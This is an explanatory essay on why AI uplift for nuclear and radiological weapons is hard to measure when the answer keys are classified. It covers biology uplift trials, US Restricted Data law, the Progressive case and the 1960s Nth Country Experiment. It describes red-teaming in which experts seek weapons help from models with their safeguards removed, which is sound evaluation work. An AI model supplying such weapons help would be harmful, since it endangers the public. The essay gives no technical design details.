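# Measuring what AI adds to nuclear and radiological weapons work when the correct answers are secret

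## Why secret answers make uplift hard to measure

AI companies and governments test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. They want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In biology, evaluators have measured this by giving people a task, letting some of them use a model, and marking the results. Results are harder to mark for nuclear weapons because governments classify much of what a marker would need to know. As a result, the companies that build the models usually cannot tell whether a model's answers about weapons are right, and the people who can judge those answers are seldom free to share their judgment.

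Measuring uplift requires a baseline, which is what the same person achieves without the model, for example with a library or a search engine. A model that correctly recites a textbook adds nothing if the person already had the textbook. Measuring uplift also requires ground truth, meaning the correct answers used to grade the work. When evaluators cannot run or grade the real task openly, they use a proxy test built from public material that they hope is close enough to the real thing. Much of the other evidence comes from red-teaming, in which experts play the adversary, try to get harmful help from a model, and report what they got. Red-teamers can follow up on a worrying answer, which a fixed test does not allow. But they usually work without a control group and compare the results with their own estimate of what a person could have managed alone.

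### A planning trial in biology

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests, gives a simple example of an uplift measurement. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not distort the results. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric that covered the main steps. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4, the stronger model, averaged 63%. Uplift is the average score with a model divided by the control group's average, which Anthropic put at 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

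A ratio means little without a threshold for what is dangerous. In its threat analysis, Anthropic judged that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less was acceptable. Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out the danger. Because of this and concerning results from other tests, it released the model under stricter protections as a precaution.

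Anthropic gave both the 25% and the 63% a margin of 13 percentage points. If those are errors on the averages, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to about 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's thresholds. With the control group at 25%, even perfect scores from everyone else would have produced a ratio of only 4, so the trial could not have reached 5. Presumably this is why Anthropic also set an alternative threshold based on "raw uplift". Every participant made critical failures, with or without Claude. Anthropic also called written trials much weaker proxies for the real task, which takes materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing.

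Few developers had published trials of this kind. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. But OpenAI, one of the six, had published a larger trial in January 2024, in which about 100 people used either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's model GPT-4.

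Two larger trials have come out since, and they seem at first to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

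*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested uplift in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models for eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated the uplift at about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

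Both teams used models from mid-2025, so neither ratio is an estimate for current models. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training (*System Card*, 2026). Readers can still see why the two trials disagree, because both teams described their tasks and grading. The ratio of 4.16 measures answers on a screen, while the ratio of 1.4 measures finished work at a laboratory bench.

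### What a classified rubric takes away

Evaluators often keep answers private, and for good reason. Zhang and colleagues withheld most of the ground truth from the team members who collected the data, and on two public question sets, a few participants found the questions online. But other people on a team like that can hold the answer key and use it to mark responses. When the key is classified, only people with a clearance (official authorisation to see secret information) may read it, which changes nearly every step of the measurement.

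Secrecy makes it hard even to write the test, because the rubric's author has to know which steps decide whether a plan works. An author without a clearance has to rely on the open literature, so the test will measure how well people know that literature. A clearance lets the author pick the steps that matter, but the questions then reveal to an informed reader what the government considers difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, described a similar problem in the security of nuclear materials and facilities in its *Research Update* (2026). After a series of expert workshops, it reported that without realistic and detailed information about threats, companies struggle to understand the paths to harm, design effective tests or set meaningful thresholds.

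Grading can then go wrong in two ways. The first is that a grader may accept a wrong answer because it looks expert. Language models write fluently about almost anything, and a grader who lacks the correct answer can judge only by appearances, such as vocabulary, confidence and references. This is a problem even where the graders are specialists and the literature is mostly open. Red-teamers who worked with Claude Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic of tenfold errors and of figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans. Zhang and colleagues think that even experts are losing the ability to judge model answers reliably.

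Specialists also disagree with one another about how much uplift a model gives. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to rate uplift from 0, for no more than textbooks and a simple web search provide, to 4, for insights only a few world-leading experts could supply. Two of the chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on that scale, while a third gave it 0. Each rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so some of the spread may reflect real differences in uplift, but it is very wide for people from the same field.

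The other error is failing to credit a correct answer. A grader without a clearance who finds no public source for a claim marks it down or leaves it blank. A grader with a clearance may recognise that the claim is correct but be unable to say so, because a tick would confirm it to anyone who reads the mark sheet. Leaving the claim blank is not much safer if the grader has ticked everything else.

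It would be convenient if the two errors cancelled out, but there is no reason why they should. Take the scores from the Opus 4 trial and treat them, for the sake of illustration, as shares of correct answers:

- If the grader misjudges one answer in five, in both directions and in both groups, 25% and 63% turn into 35% and 58%. The uplift falls from 2.5 to about 1.65.
- If the grader marks the control group perfectly, but is taken in by one in five of the wrong answers that people got with the model's help, 63% turns into 70%. The uplift rises to just over 2.8, which is past the end of the range that Anthropic called acceptable.

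So a fairly modest error rate can lead an evaluator to pass a worrying model or fail a tolerable one, and without the correct answers the evaluator cannot tell which has happened.

Secrecy also makes it harder to measure the baseline, which is what people can do without AI. Anyone can give a volunteer a search engine, but somebody still has to grade the result. Evaluators sometimes estimate the baseline instead of running a control group. In the tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Such estimates can be very wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the people without AI to finish the core tasks, but Hong and colleagues found that about half as many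 did. For a nuclear task, the person making the estimate would have to know both the secret answer and how close the open literature comes to it, and that gap may be as sensitive as the answer.

Setting a threshold takes the same knowledge. Deloitte's graders could call some mistakes in the biology plans critical because they had a view on which mistakes would make a plan fail and which would only delay it. Someone without that knowledge can count errors but can't judge how serious they are, so a plan that scores 63% might be nearly finished or might lack an essential part. Even in biology, the thresholds are unclear to outsiders. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. But he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what number would have crossed it, and he doubted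 that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability ahead of time.

Secrecy also limits what evaluators can publish. Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because it considered them too sensitive, but it shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. It does not run its own tests for nuclear risks. When material is classified, the government decides what can be released. Scores can be as revealing as the rubric, because anyone who sees a set of answers with their scores can work out the answer key. An average score or a one-line verdict reveals much less, but it gives readers almost nothing to check.

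Secret answers make it hard for anyone else to repeat the work, or even to follow small changes in it. Deloitte updated its rubric after an earlier round of the planning trial, and Anthropic reported the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7's score on the new version, 1.53, so that readers could compare the models on one scale. Hong and colleagues lowered one pass mark after their study had ended, but before they learned who had been in which group, and they disclosed the change so readers can judge whether it matters. Critics want more than disclosure when the answers are not classified. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card* (CB stands for chemical and biological) urges Anthropic to bring in third parties to develop new tests and assess the risk independently. For a classified test, only people with government clearance could fill that role, and a disputed result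 may well go back to the institution that produced it.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

A nuclear weapon produces a nuclear explosion, while a radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without one. Evaluators often group them together, but different information is secret for each. For nuclear weapons, the central secrets concern the weapon itself, and in the United States they have their own legal category, Restricted Data. For radiological weapons, the guarded information is more about how sites secure their material, where they are vulnerable, and what threats they prepare for. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this information may be classified or merely sensitive, depending on the country and the facility.

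A physicist from a weapons laboratory could be the ideal grader for a test on weapons but not know how a particular site protects its material. A security manager at that site would know the protections but couldn't grade the weapons test. A single score for "nuclear and radiological risk" needs both of them, or it depends on one person's guess about the other's field.

Anyone who tests whether AI helps with these weapons has to work around these obstacles. So did the people who asked outsiders to design a bomb on paper, long before language models existed. Five questions help explain how they did it: who set the task, who graded it, what the grader knew, what the baseline was, and what the organisers published.

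## The Atomic Energy Act and the Progressive case

In most areas of US government secrecy, information becomes secret only when an official decides that it is. For nuclear weapons, Congress made the whole subject secret and left officials to decide what to release. Lawyers and historians call this doctrine "born secret" because the information counts as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Taken literally, the doctrine could cover a magazine article, a student's essay or a chatbot's answer. The government tried to enforce it against a magazine in 1979, in United States v. Progressive, but dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

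### Restricted Data

President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created the category of Restricted Data and gave sole authority over it to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role here now belongs to the Department of Energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a handbook for officials who review documents, the 1946 rules were awkward for the armed forces. People who stored weapons or planned for their use didn't need to know how the weapons were designed, but they all needed the Commission's slow Q clearance because Congress had not separated design information from information about storage and use. When Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, it added a second category for information mainly about military use, which the Defense and Energy departments control together. This category is called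 Formerly Restricted Data, although the information is still classified. The 1954 Act also opened nuclear power to private companies, so people outside the government would increasingly produce the kind of knowledge the law covered.

The definition of Restricted Data in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition applies regardless of who produced or owns the data, or whether anyone has marked it secret, which is the textual basis for "born secret." Read literally, the definition would cover a good deal of civilian reactor engineering, so the system depends on steady declassification.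 The U.S. Code therefore requires the government to continuously review Restricted Data and release what it can without undue risk.

Ordinary classified information, which officials call National Security Information, is classified under an executive order that a president can rewrite. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and an authorised official has to decide that the information needs protection. Documents that contain only this kind of information normally lose their classification on a set date or after a set event, but Restricted Data has no expiry date. Someone must review each document that contains Restricted Data before release, and only the Energy Department's reviewers can declassify the document.

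In practice, the department does not keep everything within the definition secret permanently. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification has considered it. To keep it classified, the director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the country's security. The director weighs, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or other states, and how the public would benefit from it. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify it. Under the regulations, officials also generally presume that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data, and that basic science, civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear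 explosions are not.

So the born secret rule now applies mostly to information whose classification nobody has yet decided. If an evaluator thinks up a new question about weapons and works out the answer, that answer falls under the rule by default.

Building a test from public facts does not entirely avoid the problem. Officials may classify a statement that joins unclassified facts in a revealing way, or a large collection of unclassified items if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A good test set is a careful selection of the facts that matter most, so it is close to the kind of collection that officials may classify.

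Restricted Data also stays classified if someone leaks or publishes it, although the department will consider declassifying it when the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Anyone may write to the department to propose declassifying something, but only people who already have access to the secrets can use the formal procedure for challenging a classification, which has deadlines and appeals.

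The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made these regulations lapse after five years unless the department renewed them. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after adverse comments, but a companion proposal with the same goal stayed open, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulations lapsed, the definition and the penalties would survive because they are in the statute, but the risk test, which softens the definition, exists in this form only in the regulations.

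### Penalties and injunctions

The criminal penalties depend mainly on intent. Under the U.S. Code, a person who discloses Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. Both offences apply to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", including people with no connection to the government. Acquiring the data is a separate crime, but only for someone who intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

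A lesser offence applies to people with official ties, whatever their purpose. Present and former officials, members of the armed forces, contractors, nuclear licensees, and employees of contractors or licensees face a fine of up to $12,500 if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it. They must know, or have reason to believe, that the data is restricted and that the recipient is unauthorised. The list in the U.S. Code includes contractors of any federal agency, so it would seem to cover an AI company that sells its models to the government, along with its staff.

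If the department judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop them, before any disclosure. An injunction against a publisher is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it appears. US courts regard prior restraints as the most suspect form of censorship under the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press.

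### Clearances and the no-comment rule

Outside the Defense Department, people need a Q clearance to see Restricted Data at the Top Secret or Secret level, and the lower L clearance for the Confidential level. The Q clearance requires a much more thorough background investigation. Defense Department staff can use their department's own Top Secret or Secret clearances.

To see classified information, a person with a clearance must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information, and some subjects have further controls. The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) describes several subsets of Restricted Data with such controls, including one for weapon design. A company could therefore find a grader with a clearance who is not allowed to see the relevant answers.

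The regulations also forbid people with access to confirm or expand on the classification or technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that they know or suspect is Restricted Data. The reason given in the Code of Federal Regulations is that a comment can do more damage than the publication, because it confirms the secret's location, classification or accuracy. Denials also help narrow down what is true, so the safe practice is not to comment.

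The rule also affects people who write tests. Anyone with access who puts potentially classified material from the open literature into their own document must have it reviewed. A weapons scientist who drafted exam questions from public books would therefore have to submit them for review.

### Radiological weapons

Much of what an evaluator would want to know about radiological weapons falls outside Restricted Data. Two of the three parts of the definition concern special nuclear material, but the radioactive sources in hospitals, laboratories and factories are mostly byproduct material, a separate legal category that those two parts do not mention. The status of the weapon itself is less clear, because Congress defined an atomic weapon as a device that uses energy from nuclear fission or "nuclear transformation", and the second phrase could arguably cover a radiological weapon. The Department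 of Energy's handbook covers radiological weapons and improvised nuclear devices in one section, so reviewers evidently cannot assume that a document on radiological weapons contains no nuclear secrets.

Other rules protect information that is not Restricted Data. Officials can use the executive order to classify what the government knows about threats and weaknesses. They can also restrict some unclassified information that, as the Department of Energy puts it, "someone could use to circumvent a facility's security measures". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear material, has its own category, Safeguards Information, for detailed security arrangements at licensed sites. People do not need a clearance to see it, but they must have a background check and a need to know. Organisations that hold the more dangerous radioactive sources must similarly restrict access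 to their security plans.

The born-secret doctrine does not extend to these other categories. A private analyst who works out how someone might misuse a hospital source has probably not created classified information, although publishing the analysis could still be reckless. Here the evaluator's difficulty is instead that the correct answers are spread over many sites and several agencies, each with its own rules about who may see them.

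### United States v. Progressive

*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about the hydrogen bomb and the secrecy around it. Morland, who had no security clearance, pieced together an account of how the bomb works from public books and articles, visits to weapons plants, and interviews with people who knew the field. The magazine's editors opposed the arms race. They wanted to show that the bomb's workings were no longer secret, and that officials were using secrecy to keep citizens out of the debate.

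Before publication, the magazine sent material from the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to verify its accuracy. The officials could not do so without confirming secrets. Instead, they told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it without that data. The editors refused the offer, but they had learned a good deal from the reply about how accurate Morland's article was.

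The government went to court, and on 9 March 1979 the federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from disclosing any Restricted Data in the article (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). Government lawyers accepted that some of the material was already public. They argued that Morland had combined ideas that nobody had combined in public before, and that the result was Restricted Data even though he had never had access to a secret document. The magazine replied that an injunction would violate the First Amendment. According to The Press's report from the hearing, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), it also argued that the article contained only material already in the public domain.

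Both sides submitted sworn statements about how much the article gave away. The secretaries of state, defense and energy supported the government, as did Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the Second World War. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory argued that a competent reader could find the same ideas in published work. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, also disputed the government's case. Bethe and Kidder both knew the classified physics, but this did not settle how much a reader could learn without Morland's article, which was much of what the two sides disagreed about.

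The secrecy rules applied to the trial too. The government classified parts of the statements, including some from the magazine's own experts. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read them. The defendants declined clearances of their own, because accepting would have given the government a say over what they wrote afterwards, so their lawyers could not tell them what was in the classified parts.

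Warren hoped that a panel of experts could mediate, but the editors refused to negotiate over what they saw as a constitutional right. According to The Press, Warren said he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid a situation that might "establish a dangerous precedent". After a hearing on 26 March, he granted a preliminary injunction, which the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive* calls the first of its kind in American history. Courts had briefly stopped newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but only while judges considered the government's request.

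Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by sparing it some false starts. This was an estimate of what AI evaluators call uplift. He made it even though he could not judge the physics himself and the experts before him disagreed.

Warren then had to explain why this case differed from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that those papers were historical and that Congress had passed no law allowing an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly provided for one. In 1931 the Supreme Court had suggested that the government might stop a newspaper from printing wartime troop movements, and Warren thought technical information on the hydrogen bomb was comparable. He also reasoned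 that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war, whose victims would lose their free speech along with their lives.

I doubt a publisher would win many cases argued that way, because the second harm is so large that it outweighs the first at almost any probability, and Warren did not put a probability on it. People who set thresholds for AI models have a similar problem when they cannot say how much a given answer would help.

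The government's account of what was already public soon weakened. In May, Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. It contained the kind of information the government was trying to keep out of the magazine. Officials withdrew the report and said they had declassified it by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused in June.

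The case ended because a newspaper published another account of the hydrogen bomb. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, had jokingly announced a contest to design one. The winner would be the first person whose design the Department of Energy classified, which made classification a kind of grade. Hansen then wrote a long letter to a US senator with his own account of the bomb and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley, California, but on 16 September the *Press Connection*, a small daily in Madison, printed the letter. The government abandoned the case the next day.

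On 1 October 1979, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) without discussing the issues. The magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court had decided whether Congress can make a private person's own work secret, or whether a judge may stop its publication. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, writes that Warren's opinion "continues to provide precedent" for later decisions on classification. This is true only in a weak sense, because a preliminary ruling by one trial judge may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

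### Private answer keys and model output

The current Code of Federal Regulations allows the department to classify information that someone generated without a government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that decision, and it must be in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the notice need not give any details. The author would still learn from the notice that the work contained something worth protecting, which is how Hansen's contestants were supposed to find out that they had won.

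It is unclear whether a private answer key is classified before the Secretary signs anything. On one reading, a correct key on weapon design is Restricted Data as soon as its author finishes it, because the definition covers all data on the subject. On the other, private information becomes classified only when the Secretary decides that it is. The regulations give some support to both readings. Officials presume that new information within the definition is classified, but private information has a special procedure that would seem unnecessary if it were already classified. Students who designed bombs on paper in the 1970s raised much the same question.

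The legal risk grows with the quality of the test, because a complete and correct answer key might be what the law is meant to protect, while there is little reason to classify one full of mistakes. An evaluator without a clearance may not be able to tell which kind they have written.

Evaluators could ask the Department of Energy to review their test questions. Anyone who produces material that may contain Restricted Data and wants to publish it must submit it for review first. But if existing guidance doesn't settle whether the material is classified, officials must protect it as at least Secret until they decide. An evaluator who submits a test set might therefore learn that it can no longer be kept on an ordinary computer. The review can also reveal sensitive information, because an evaluator who gets nine questions out of ten cleared has reason to think the tenth contains something classified.

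Grading raises a more serious problem. When a grader with a security clearance marks an answer correct, that can confirm a secret to company staff who have no clearance. The no-comment rule refers to the "open literature", which hardly describes a private conversation with a chatbot. I doubt this gap helps the grader much, because the statute restricts passing on the data itself, regardless of where the company got its copy.

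A mark could also change the company's legal position. The offences depend on what a person intends, knows or has reason to believe. A company that cannot tell whether its model's answers are right can plausibly argue that it had no reason to think they contained Restricted Data. It can no longer make that argument once a government expert has told it which ones do. This follows from the wording of the statute, and the court in the Progressive case did not decide it, but a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to learn only a general verdict.

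The born secret doctrine has not been tested on a language model's output. The argument for applying it is that the definition covers all data on the subject regardless of origin, and the regulations apply to information in any physical or electronic form. A model that combines public sources into a new account of a weapon would be doing something like what Morland did, and the government argued that the doctrine covered his work.

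The same comparison also suggests that the government's position might be weak, because the courts never settled whether it could suppress Morland's work. Enforcement would be even harder with a model, because the offences require a person who has the data and communicates it with the necessary knowledge or intent. The U.S. Code's definition of a person includes companies but not software, so the possible defendants would be the developer, who may never have seen the answer, and the user who asked for it. It is also unclear whether a developer "has" information that its model could produce but has not yet produced. If the developer does, the model itself might count as classified material, which would be hard to reconcile with selling it to the public.

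An organisation can avoid most of these questions if everyone who writes, answers or grades a test has a clearance before the work begins. The physicists whom the Livermore laboratory asked in the 1960s to design a bomb from public sources had clearances before they started.

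## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two young physicists to design one using only public information. A third joined them in 1965. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment. The participants worked on an actual weapon design instead of a proxy test, and the people who graded the design knew the classified physics. AI evaluators can rarely arrange either condition.

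The experiment became widely known in 2003, when journalists interviewed two of the participants. Popular accounts have often treated it as proof that designing a bomb is easy, but the public records support a weaker claim, mainly because the government has never released the grades. For example, the summary of Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2003) states that three researchers with no nuclear knowledge "could design a working atom bomb". *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (*Nautilus*, 2026) concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could do the same.

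### What Livermore wanted to know

During the 1950s, US intelligence analysts tried to predict which country would be fourth to build nuclear weapons. France became the fourth when it tested a bomb in 1960, and analysts began to write about the "Nth country", meaning any of an unknown number that might follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has published the main public records of the experiment and says historians still have more to learn about why the laboratory's managers ran it.

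W. J. Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who coordinated the technical side, gave some of the reasoning behind the experiment in briefings to officials. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) includes a transcript. Frank said that after the Second World War, many people believed the atomic bomb had a secret that somebody could hand to another country on a few sheets of paper. Most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to pass on. The conditions in which countries had actually built bombs were fairly well known, but nobody had looked closely at the minimum a country would need.

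To find that minimum for design, Livermore left out most of what a country would have to do, including engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material. The organisers also ignored the treaties that a country might break. Under the rules, the physicists were to assume that any material could be made in any shape, so that they would not spend time on manufacturing or procurement.

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) contains the experiment's rules, an account by the designers and a critique by two other Livermore physicists. The stated purpose was to find out whether "a few well trained people", with modest effort and no contact with classified information, could design a credible nuclear explosive. The participants could use any unclassified information they found, but had to keep written records so that the organisers could identify every source.

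Some later accounts name the wrong sponsor. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) corrected a newspaper that had called the experiment a US Army project, and Nautilus credits the Pentagon. Livermore, a civilian laboratory under the Atomic Energy Commission, set the task, and it also supplied the participants' technical help and graded their work.

### Choosing people who did not know

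The first two participants were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who came to Livermore in 1964 as postdoctoral researchers on one-year appointments. Robert Selden, an army officer assigned to the laboratory, joined in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn the physics of solids, and Selden liquid helium at very low temperatures.

Selden had prepared for the job interview by trying to remember everything he knew about nuclear physics, which was not much. The interviewer did not seem to mind, and Selden found the conversation strange. He understood it only when he reached Livermore and learned about the experiment.

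The participants' prior knowledge was part of the baseline, so Livermore needed a record of it. Before they learned the result, Dobson and Selden wrote down their earlier education and reading, and what they remembered about nuclear weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics but had taught himself some of it for his thesis. Selden had taken a one-semester course with a professor who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Both knew in outline what a fission bomb was. They were trained research physicists with no experience of weapons, so "no nuclear knowledge" is an exaggeration, and the word "students" in the headlines of Nautilus and *The Guardian* is wrong.

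They were also better than average. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. He said that Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and he placed the three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. A government with a good university system could find many people of that standard, but a criminal or terrorist group might not find any.

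All three received Q clearances, although they were not supposed to see any secrets, because any weapon design they produced would be classified from the moment it existed. They worked inside the laboratory's fence and kept their notes in classified notebooks. The result was legally Secret, although Frank told audiences that someone had described it as "Unclassified-Restricted Data", a category that does not exist.

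### Keeping the answers from leaking

Running the experiment at a weapons laboratory was convenient but risky, because many people around the participants knew the answers. Livermore was especially worried about what Frank called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A designer who mentioned an idea over lunch and saw an expert look impressed would have learned something that was not in the public literature. The organisers therefore kept the team apart from weapons staff and required all substantive communication about the work to be in writing.

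The participants took this seriously. They listed the buildings they had visited and the conversations that might have given something away. Dobson said that when a colleague started to talk about weapons, he cut the colleague off and left. In December 1965 they attended a talk on the weapons programme for employees' families. The speaker said he would try not to say anything useful to any Nth country that might be listening, and Selden thought the talk contained nothing useful.

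In their list of possible leaks, Dobson and Selden noted that they would not have counted any of the remarks as a leak if they had heard them outside the laboratory from someone who knew nothing about weapons. The remarks mattered only because the speakers were known to have the secret knowledge. The same is true in any test of this kind, and the government's no-comment rule is based on the same reasoning.

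Dobson and Selden thought the leaks had told them little or nothing useful. They may be right, but they were judging themselves. Reviewers have removed much of the detail from the public version, so nobody outside the government can check their list against the design.

### Help from the laboratory staff

A country with a weapons programme would have people to run experiments and large calculations. Livermore gave that role to a committee of its senior staff. To get a calculation, an experiment or a literature search, the designers had to write down the problem, the conditions to assume and the kind of result they wanted. Frank coordinated the technical correspondence, and the staff replied in writing. The designers received the results of computer calculations but not the programs that produced them.

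Frank's chronology describes at least one component test and the final test of the whole device as hypothetical. The rules required any experiments done for the team to rely only on information and techniques from the open literature. But the result of a hypothetical test had to come from a calculation or from what the Livermore staff already knew, which was a great deal.

The most valuable help Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden received was probably being able to assume that the committee's answers were competent. Designers in a new weapons programme would have to decide which results to believe, because some instruments would fail and some technicians would make mistakes. An expert would also have found it hard to forget the classified answer while deciding which public method to use or how precise a reply should be, so the staff could have steered the team away from mistakes even while following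 every rule.

But the arrangement also held the team back, because the staff answered only the questions they were asked. Frank compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The designers felt that finding the right questions was a major part of the problem.

They also lost time to the paperwork. They spent hours choosing the wording of a request or working out what an answer meant, and each side sometimes misunderstood the other. At first they were embarrassed to show senior physicists how little they knew, so they put off some requests and never made others. Frank thought it mattered more that they had missed the chance to explain and defend their ideas to equally talented colleagues with different backgrounds. A real programme would have provided this chance from the start.

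It is unclear whether the help outweighed the handicaps. The complete correspondence would be the best evidence, because a reader could count how many wrong ideas the designers corrected on their own and how many they dropped after an answer from the committee. Livermore collected the correspondence in a separate secret report in 1967, which the Archive has not published.

### The timetable and the three person-years

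Livermore expected the experiment to take a year and reappointed Dobson and Pipkorn when the year ended without a finished design. The team completed its first full design in December 1965. Pipkorn left the project in 1966 to join the regular staff, and Dobson and Selden completed the first version of the final design that April. They submitted the final design in September and a full report in December. In early 1967 they made their last corrections, including a change to the predicted yield, the energy the explosion would release. Livermore tested the device on paper on 10 April 1967. The committee gave a party to celebrate the team as the sixth nuclear power.

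Frank put the total effort at three person-years over about two and a half calendar years. The designers' own breakdown adds up to about 3.1 person-years. In the first year and a half, Dobson gave the project a quarter of his time and Pipkorn half, and Selden worked on it full-time for the last six months of that period. In 1966 Dobson worked half-time and Selden full-time.

The figure is often quoted on its own as the effort needed to design a bomb, but it is hard to interpret because it includes time spent writing. In 1966 the designers estimated that their main report had taken half a person-year, although they thought that writing it had also improved their understanding. According to the 1969 account, the report and other documentation took almost half of the whole effort. If both estimates are roughly right, the design itself took between one and a half and two and a half person-years.

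However, the breakdown counts only the three designers, not the committee members who interpreted their requests or the staff who ran their calculations. A country would also need people to do that work, so the whole design would take more than three person-years.

The team also decided for itself when to stop. Livermore had set no deadline after the first year and no standard for finishing, and the designers assumed that submitting a design for testing would end the work. By late 1965 they had a design they could have submitted. They continued because they wanted to be sure it would work and thought satisfactory calculations would take only a month or two, but the calculations took much longer. They later wrote that if they had known how long the rest would take, they would have submitted a design at their earlier level of understanding.

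So the quality of the final design depended partly on bad planning. With a fixed deadline, Livermore would have graded earlier, cruder work and might have reached a different verdict. The participants' motivation also mattered. They admitted that they worked hardest when the committee wanted to see their notebooks.

### What counted as success

The task was to design a "credible" explosive with a "militarily significant" yield. Livermore put no number on either term, at least in the public record. When someone at a briefing asked the designers whether they had received a definition of a militarily significant yield, they quoted the original instructions that a few such weapons should have "a significant effect" on a small nation's foreign relations. A physicist cannot calculate whether a design meets that political standard.

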